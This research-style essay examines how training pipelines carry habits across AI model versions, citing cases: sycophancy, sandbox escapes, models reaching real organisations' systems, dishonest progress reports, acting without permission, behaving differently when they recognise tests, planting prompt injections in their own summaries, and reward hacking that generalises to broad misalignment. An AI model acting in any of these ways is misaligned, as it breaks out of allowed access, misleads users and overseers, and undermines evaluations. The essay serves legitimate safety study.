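Suppose a model is 20% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions, and its confidence is accurate. If it always answers, at one point per correct answer, it scores about 200 points and makes about 800 false statements. If it always responds "I don't know", it scores zero. However unsure the model is, guessing has the higher expected score under any rule that scores a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

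Now let each error cost c points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p)c

from answering, and zero from declining. The two are equal when c = p / (1 − p). For a model that is 20% sure, the break-even penalty is 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter of a point, and any larger penalty makes it better to decline. A tester who wants answers only from models that are at least 75% sure should deduct three points per error, and for 90% the deduction is nine. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in the question, so that a model knows when to answer.

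They also argued that adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's hallucination tests did not directly block a launch. A benchmark used only to compare models can still affect which training recipes and candidates a developer keeps, even though it isn't used in training. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the incentive to guess applies to every rollout.

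Some tests deduct points for errors. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, takes off one point for a wrong answer and none for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. HealthBench also has negative criteria, which lower an answer's score when it meets them. But deductions work only if the grader notices the errors, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger on HealthBench's negative criteria than on its positive ones. A penalty for errors could therefore fall more heavily on models unrelated to the judge.

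### Leaderboards as a selection pressure

Leaderboards turn small differences in scores into ranks, so even a modest bias matters. Awuni and colleagues compared their average family lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard based on a judge's choices between answers. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. They compared only sizes and did not rerank the leaderboard. In their own tests, using a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the results relative to a panel balanced across families.

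A bias matters more when a developer can try many candidates and promote the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of N answers increases any trait that is common enough among the top scorers, and that a larger N puts more weight on the extremes. The same reasoning applies to candidate models. Suppose 20% of a developer's candidates have some habit, and the leaderboard always scores those above the rest. The top scorer among ten candidates then has the habit 89% of the time, since it lacks the habit only if all ten do (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%). Real scores are noisier, which weakens the effect.

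### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Developers sometimes stop using a test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem only if its code passes all the hidden tests. It became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI introduced it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on it, and urged other developers to do the same.

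The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, hadn't solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't given in the problem, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If those 82 problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score so far.

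Models could still solve flawed problems if they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. The hidden tests for one problem required a setting that the problem did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes while solving the problem. A developer who promoted candidate models by this score would increasingly have selected them for having seen the test.

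The audit covered only problems that a model often failed. That sample includes tests that are too strict, but it would mostly miss tests that accept bad code, because models tend to pass those. Lenient tests are more likely to sustain an unwanted behavior, and developers have less reason to investigate them because they raise scores.

A test can stay in use after one company stops reporting scores on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but also describes the research group's own evaluations on 484 of the problems. Epoch AI upgraded the software for these evaluations in the same month that OpenAI stopped reporting scores.

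## Records of released models: two developer accounts and measurements across versions

Liu and colleagues made two unrelated chatbots wordier with a single reward model. It is harder to tell whether this happens in commercial pipelines, because outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI has traced two unwanted behaviors, the goblins and the flattery that came with an update to GPT-4o, to particular steps of its own process. Developers also publish test results for successive models, which cover many more behaviors but reveal much less about their causes.

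### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. "Goblin" had become 2.75 times as common in ChatGPT as before the launch, and "gremlin" about 1.5 times as common. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the use of "goblin" could have risen, for example, from one response in 100,000 to about three.

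The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most of the goblins came from users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. ChatGPT offered several such styles, and this one came with a system prompt asking for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the rates relative to the average:

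Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

The first rate is about 78 times the second. Some of that gap may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about fantasy games.

OpenAI had designed one reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. With help from Codex, the company's coding agent, staff compared the scores of training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Because each comparison was between outputs for the same task, the result can't be due to goblins being more relevant to some tasks than others.

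OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must have been at least 21, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 76.2%. If the signal were equally likely to lean either way in each dataset, it would lean toward creatures in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because staff picked out this signal after it stood out from the others.

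The signal was meant to reward playfulness, and playful answers may simply mention goblins more often, so the audit doesn't show that the signal rewarded the words themselves. If it rewarded only playfulness, a developer who removed the words but kept the signal could expect some other playful tic to replace them.

Mentions of goblins also became more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses with it. Staff tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. This is plausible, but anything that raised creature words everywhere, such as fine-tuning data that already contained many of them, could produce the same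 pattern. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

The company describes a loop that could have strengthened the habit, in which some rewarded outputs that mentioned creatures became examples for supervised fine-tuning and made the model even more likely to mention them. Staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

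In terms of the Price equation, the reward signal supplied the selection, and the fine-tuning data carried its results into later training. The evidence for selection is stronger, because OpenAI found the words in the fine-tuning data but doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins without those examples.

OpenAI also considered whether the models had picked up a general internet trend, but rejected this because a trend should have spread more evenly across personalities. That seems right about why goblin mentions increased, but the first mentions could still have come from web text. Text about fantasy games presumably links nerdiness with goblins, which would have given the reward signal an association to amplify.

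### Four repairs and a missing count

OpenAI made four changes:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, shortly after it launched GPT-5.4.
- It removed the reward signal that favored creatures.
- It filtered training data that contained creature words.
- It added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, telling the model not to bring up goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

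GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after the first change. Based on the earlier figures, if everyone who used Nerdy had switched to ordinary settings and then seen goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model's weights.

GPT-5.5 started training before staff found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. This is the strongest sign in OpenAI's account that the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had encouraged it. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 began from GPT-5.4's weights, so the habit could have come from the reward signal, the fine-tuning data, the old weights or some combination.

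The developer retired the Nerdy personality about four months after the first count, and had begun work on the next model in the meantime. A developer that takes longer to diagnose a habit than to start its next model will release at least one more model with the habit, even if the eventual repair works perfectly.

The Codex instruction is a different sort of repair because it leaves the weights unchanged. The model keeps the capacity for the behavior, just as Hodgson's firm keeps its capacities at night. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references back.

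Outsiders had only limited evidence of the habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had found evidence of goblins in its own traffic. The post also describes about an hour of testing that failed to get OpenAI's models to bring up goblins in simple one-question chats, with or without the Codex prompt. A short test can easily miss a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in one response out of 1,000, a batch of 100 responses will contain none about 90% of the time.

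Goblin counts for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models would show whether the repairs worked, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any. Counts for GPT-6 Astra would be especially informative, because it seems to have inherited no weights but was trained on text from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the two models with the most goblins. The filter should have removed the words themselves, but not a generally playful style.

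OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* reports that the company trained these two models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra. If all three models mentioned goblins unusually often, the shared methods would be an obvious possible cause. If none did, the repairs would probably be the reason, but the result wouldn't show which repair worked, because OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data together.

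### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days. OpenAI rolled it out over April 24 and 25, 2025. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

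The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the problem, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, as experiments on preference data also suggest. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

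Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up to a large one. Suppose flattering answers start with a total reward 0.4 points below honest ones, and each of three changes raises them by 0.15 points relative to honest answers. Suppose also that the starting model flatters half the time. The formula from Shapira and colleagues, with a penalty strength of 0.1, then gives these results:

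| Changes included | Flattering answer's lead in reward | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 1.8% |
| Any one | −0.25 | 7.6% |
| Any two | −0.10 | 27% |
| All three | +0.05 | 62% |

A team that tested each change separately would never see a rate above 7.6%. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, so it relies on evaluating the combined model to catch such problems.

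### Why the launch was a failure of promotion

Training will sometimes produce a bad candidate, which the developer can reject when deciding whether to promote it. OpenAI could easily have done so here, because it already had a less sycophantic model in service.

OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

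Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it because of their approval, despite the testers' impressions. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test couldn't serve as an independent check on what the new reward signal had done, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were part of that signal and are also among the results OpenAI looks at in its A/B tests. If those clicks favor flattery, they train the model to flatter and then make the flattering model look better in the test. Users who enjoy having their anger confirmed are also unlikely to report it as a fault.

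The behavior stopped quickly once the old version was restored, so something in the update must have caused most of it. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed or whether the update would have been acceptable with only two of its changes.

### What OpenAI promised, and a later cancellation

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and add sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also promised better A/B tests, an optional trial phase for some releases, and notes on the known limitations of each update.

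Nearly all of these changes concern how OpenAI tests, approves and announces a model. The list doesn't include dropping the thumbs signal or limiting its weight. Better release decisions can stop a sycophantic candidate from reaching the public, but if training keeps producing such candidates, the people who make those decisions will remain under pressure.

OpenAI published its account a week after the launch, too early to show whether GPT-4o's successors were less sycophantic. Comparing their scores on a single test would not settle the question either, because a company that blocks launches over a sycophancy test selects for models that pass it, and these could still flatter users in ways the test doesn't measure. A better check would compare successive models on new conversations, scored by people who hadn't seen the test and who knew which of the users' claims were false.

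Some later evidence about how OpenAI makes promotion decisions comes from September 2026, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had improved in at least one respect: it was less lazy. But it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes the same newspaper's report that it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

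This time OpenAI blocked a launch because of the model's behavior, as it had promised in 2025. The decision was easier than the one in 2025 because test results showed that the new model was worse. In 2025, some testers had a bad impression of the model, but the measurements looked good. The GPT-6.1 cancellation shows that OpenAI will act on a measured regression. It doesn't show whether the company will keep the harder part of its promise, which was to act on qualitative doubts even when the measurements look good.

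### A steep fall in sandbox violations

Neither account includes repeated measurements of one behavior under fixed conditions, but Anthropic's sandbox tests come closer. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

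The fall from 39% to 3.3% is much too large to be due to chance unless the number of scenarios was tiny. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means almost nothing, because Anthropic would need to run more than 100,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting a true difference that small. The series therefore shows one large drop, sometime between Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, after which the rate stayed about the same.

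Several changes could have produced the drop. Anthropic might have added training examples in which a model stays inside its sandbox, or a reward signal that penalizes leaving. It might have stopped rewarding solutions that relied on outside files. The two models might also have started from different weights, since Opus and Mythos are separate product lines. Any of these would produce the same three numbers, so to identify the carrier, Anthropic would have to change one while holding the others fixed, as in the four-run test.

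Anthropic had a reason to act. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. If Anthropic responded by training against this kind of behavior, the drop would fit Tillman's view that well-defined, noticeable behaviors are fairly easy to change.

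The drop also applies only to the test conditions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise describes the improvement as a result from controlled tests. Mythos 5.1, released between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, shows how much can depend on the setting. During outside testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. A rate can't be calculated from a single incident, so it can't fill the gap in the series.

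### A rise in models that recognize tests

Over the same months, Claude models became more likely to treat a situation as a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of this in their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The table shows how often transcripts scored 6 or more, beside the sandbox results.

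| Claude model | Went outside the weakened sandbox | Internal awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The two series could be connected. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, more awareness will lower the rate of bad behavior in tests while leaving real use unchanged. Suppose Mythos 5 never recognized the sandbox as a test, and Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it recognizes the test but otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did. To bring the rate from 39% down to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognize the test in 92% of scenarios. If it did so in 43%, the rate would fall only to about 22%.

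Awareness at the level measured in the audit would thus explain less than half of the drop. But the audit and the sandbox tests use different scenarios, and a deliberately weakened sandbox may be easier to recognize than an ordinary conversation. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a model that decides a scenario is artificial might take more risks because nothing real is at stake. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior, and that its wording leaves even the prevalence of awareness unclear.

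Counts of voiced suspicion can also rise because some other behavior changed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page summarizing Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview (described in April 2026), reports about 30% more such comments from that model than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the newer model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. Suppose a model mentions testing in a tenth of its refusals and nowhere else. If it starts refusing 30% more requests, its comments about testing will also rise by 30%, even though it is no more likely to suspect a test during any one refusal.

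The same behavior has appeared under different training procedures. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. That model's voiced awareness of being tested increased during training and ended at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two models were trained differently. The speaker also describes an experiment on training models not to scheme. Researchers removed every example that mentioned being tested from the early-stage training data, but such mentions still became more common later in training, even though the run was short.

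These cases suggest that a model can show the behavior without learning it from its predecessors' visible comments about testing. The speaker concludes that we should expect the behavior by default in any developer's models trained with modern reinforcement learning. That is possible, but two Claude models and one small experiment can't establish it. Anthropic's two procedures may have differed in some steps but shared the one that produces the behavior, and both models probably learned from much of the same web text.

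Public text could plausibly carry at least part of this behavior from one model to the next. Another LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by the evaluation company Apollo. Muse Spark expressed awareness of being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Its written reasoning named Apollo and METR, another evaluator, and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps set to tempt a model into misbehaving. The model must have learned those names from its training text, and evaluators publish many of their methods online. If a developer replaced its weights, graders and synthetic data but pretrained on the same web pages, the new model would still recognize Apollo's name. Shared web text can explain how a model recognizes a test, but not why it acts on that recognition.

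### Weaknesses that barely changed

Measurements that stay level across versions get less attention, but they may be the most relevant to persistence. Anthropic tests how well its models help experts plan difficult biological work. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the company reports that this model, "like previous models", shows subtle but pervasive failures of judgment. It cites only loosely relevant papers and overestimates how new a small variation on existing work is. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had similarly reported in the card for Opus 5.5 that that model hadn't improved on several weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 that the company considered important in deciding how dangerous it could be.

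The difference from the sandbox results may come from how easily each behavior can be checked. A program can check whether a model opened a file outside its sandbox, so a developer can easily reward the right behavior. Judging whether an idea is really new takes an expert, and a grader that shares the model's weakness will miss the mistake. If Anthropic uses earlier Claude models to judge such work, their scores could pass the same overestimates from one generation to the next. But Anthropic may equally have had no wish to fix this weakness, because poor judgment in biology makes a model less useful to somebody trying to build a weapon.

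Within a single release, some other behaviors improved and others got worse, and a company cannot promote the improvements without the rest of the model. Compared with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given at least as well as Opus 5 in every such test that Anthropic reports. But when tested as an agent without the usual added safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

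A reader who picked only one of these results could describe Opus 5.5 as safer or less safe than its predecessor, depending on which one. Selective reading can mislead in the same way for any series of versions, because behaviors that change dramatically get headlines and charts. A reader who looked only at headlines would therefore underestimate how many behaviors persist unchanged.

### How behaviors get into the record

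A developer can report a behavior only after someone notices it. Mentions of goblins were easy to find because the word is unusual, yet even then the first count depended on one researcher's request. A habit of slightly overstating confidence has no single word to search for, so it could persist through just as many models without anyone counting it.

Serious incidents can go unnoticed too. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began the large review of old transcripts, in which it found its own three incidents, only after that disclosure. A chart of known incidents would show an increase that July, but part of the increase would come from Anthropic's decision to search old transcripts.

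Disclosure policies also change. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior from the previous six months and a new framework for publishing more. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, explains that the company now wants to report such behavior soon after observing it, even if it has not yet explained or fixed the problem. In one report, an unreleased model summarizing its work during long tasks wrote instructions into the summaries that acted as prompt injections, hidden commands that a later copy of the model might follow. OpenAI counted 27 cases during training. Without the number of summaries it checked, readers can't convert that count to a rate or compare it with another model's.

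More disclosure makes later models look worse than earlier ones that received less scrutiny. Canceled releases have the opposite effect. A series of released models will omit GPT-6.1 Astra, whose behavior had become worse. Anyone who wants to know what a pipeline tends to produce also needs results for the rejected candidates, because the released models have already been filtered. Publicity can also serve its own purpose, and Reece suspects that OpenAI arranged the newspaper story about GPT-6.1 Astra to lower expectations just before its developer conference.

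Outside evaluators only partly reduce the dependence on developers. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well it can do AI research, under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. METR's observations date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that another METR report calls early. Anthropic released the model on November 9, and further training in between could have changed the results.

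Developers may also correct the published documents after release. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and removed a quotation from it the next day because the words had come from Opus 4.6, an older model. The mistake was small, but it could have led a researcher to cite the quotation as evidence that a habit had survived into the new model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. It considers the specific training processes separately, and lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Experience with earlier models is reasonable evidence if the pipeline has changed little. But a pipeline that preserves good behavior can also preserve flaws that earlier tests missed, in which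 case each clean result from the same tests would add less reassurance than the one before.

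## Attempts to find and change the step responsible

The four-run test can show that a habit comes from the procedure, but not which part of it sustains the habit. To end the habit, a developer has to find that part and change it without causing a new problem. Researchers have had some success with both, though many repairs only hid the behavior.

### Comparing scores on paired outputs

The easiest way to search for the step responsible is to check which reward signals score outputs with the behavior higher than outputs for the same task without it. OpenAI used this method to find the signal that favored mentions of goblins. Developers already have the outputs and the graders, so they don't need to train a new model.

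As in the goblin case, the comparison can't show whether a signal rewards the behavior itself or something that goes along with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that based rewards on a hidden measure of answer quality. The researchers also gave some answers a trait that was only correlated with quality. That trait became more common during training, and traits correlated with poor answers became rarer, very much as the Price equation predicts. A trait that no answer showed could not spread.

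The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting what will spread than for choosing a repair. OpenAI could have edited the creature words out of some playful answers and scored them again. Unchanged scores would have meant that the signal was rewarding something else in those answers.

Training also combines several signals, which together may favor a trait that one of them discourages. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. Apollo's researchers want such measurements to help developers fix the causes of unwanted traits.

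### Comparing stages of training

A developer that has saved a model after each stage of training can test the saved versions to find the stage at which a behavior appeared. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, objected to each answer in 11 ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

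The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference optimization, and stayed about level through the final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers then repeated preference optimization with different parts of its data. In about half of the preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

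| Preference data | How often the trained model gave in |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 12% |
| All the data | 32% |
| Only the pairs from the two Qwen models | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% of the dataset consisted of longer conversations, and just 11 examples had a user correcting a fact. The model didn't give in wrongly in any of those 11. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate by less than half as much, so the model seems to have learned mainly from the contrast between the two writers.

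Blank and colleagues got a similar result with Tülu 3 8B, which has a different base model. Its official preference training had slightly lowered the rate, but the rate more than doubled when they had the same two Qwen models rewrite the responses. The procedure therefore produced the habit in a second base model, as it would in the four-run test if the procedure were the carrier.

The likely fix is to change which models write the responses. Pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models raised the rate much less. Reversing the labels would presumably also teach the model to prefer worse answers.

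This kind of search takes a lot of training and testing. The researchers trained 15 models just to compare pairs of writers, and they used 11,000 test conversations to measure each rate. The search can also miss a second cause, such as a final stage that could produce the habit by itself. Checking for this would require a run that skips the preference stage and keeps the final one.

### Tracing a behavior to training examples

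Data attribution methods try to identify the individual training examples that taught a model a behavior. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the AI research company Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, which began during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations, to find preference pairs that pushed the model toward complying. Removing those pairs and retraining significantly reduced the behavior.

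The method can also reveal changes that nobody would have thought to test for. In *predictive data debugging*, Goodfire examined about 260,000 preference pairs to predict what a model would learn from them. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports that one cluster of pairs made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Attribution has also helped with a commercial model. *where do llm values come from* cites Anthropic's finding that certain datasets led Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

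*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that probes perform about as well as more elaborate methods and run more than ten times faster. In one of its experiments, training on only the "safest" 5% of a dataset improved a model's capability as much as training on all of it, with less harmful output. However, training on the full dataset had raised harmful output by only about 2%, so there was little harm to remove.

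Filtering fails for many other behaviors. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to remove habits that OLMo picks up in supervised fine-tuning, such as telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet the model used the phrase just as often after the researchers removed the 10% of documents that their methods ranked as most responsible for it. For most behaviors, no method did better than removing documents at random.

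The researchers could also reproduce most of the model's general assistant behaviors by training on a narrow part of the data. Perhaps the pretrained model already associates these behaviors with assistants, so almost any assistant training brings them out. Blank and colleagues had similar trouble with sycophancy, which barely fell when they removed up to 60,000 preference pairs.

Attribution is even harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In three runs of a closely matched setup, leaving out the rollouts given extra reward and retraining lowered the rate of this response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts had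 no effect.

Nautiyal had planted the habit and so knew which rollouts to remove. A developer would have to find them, and the standard methods, which compare gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights), did this poorly. They seemed to find the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking steps by the size of the adjustment worked about as well. Among the early steps that had changed the weights, no method did much better than chance.

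A developer who did only one run could also have misjudged the habit's strength. The three main runs used identical settings, but by the end the model gave the nonsense answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training tasks

Finding a flawed step doesn't always make it easy to fix. Coding tasks often have loopholes, and a model that exploits one to get a high score is reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards this. They taught a model about reward hacking through synthetic documents and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production pipeline, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The model became broadly misaligned, well beyond cheating on code.

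MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the reward hacking, making later safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in other settings.

Whether cheating generalizes to broader misbehavior may depend on the setup. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained only by reinforcement learning learned to exploit loopholes, and sometimes found new ones, but hardly changed in other ways.

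### Permitting the unwanted act

In the third remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that permits or requests the unwanted act, then leaves that sentence out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) explains the method with a simplified account in which training raises a trait to the level that the grader rewards, whatever the prompt. If the prompt has already raised the trait close to that level, training changes the model very little.

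Suppose a model cheats on 10% of coding tasks under an ordinary prompt and 80% under a prompt that permits cheating, and training with a flawed grader raises either rate to 95% (these numbers are invented). Training with the ordinary prompt adds 85 percentage points. Training with the permissive prompt adds only 15, and if two-thirds of that increase carries over to ordinary prompts, the model will cheat on 20% of ordinary tasks. If the permissive prompt had raised cheating only to 20% before training, training would add 75 points, and the same carryover would bring the ordinary rate to 60%.

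Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicit more of the unwanted behavior before training leave less of it afterward. Such prompts can be hard to find, because a well-behaved model may refuse to misbehave even with permission. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behavior, and suggests refusals as a possible reason. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

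The method also leaves the model able to misbehave. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious. The models behaved well under default prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

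### Misbehavior that returns on cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several common ways to counteract training data that makes a model broadly misaligned. Each worked on the usual test questions, but the misbehavior returned when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

In one repair, the researchers diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

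| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of bad data by more than three-quarters lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by only about a tenth and GPT-4.1's by a little over a quarter. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code was 5% of the data.

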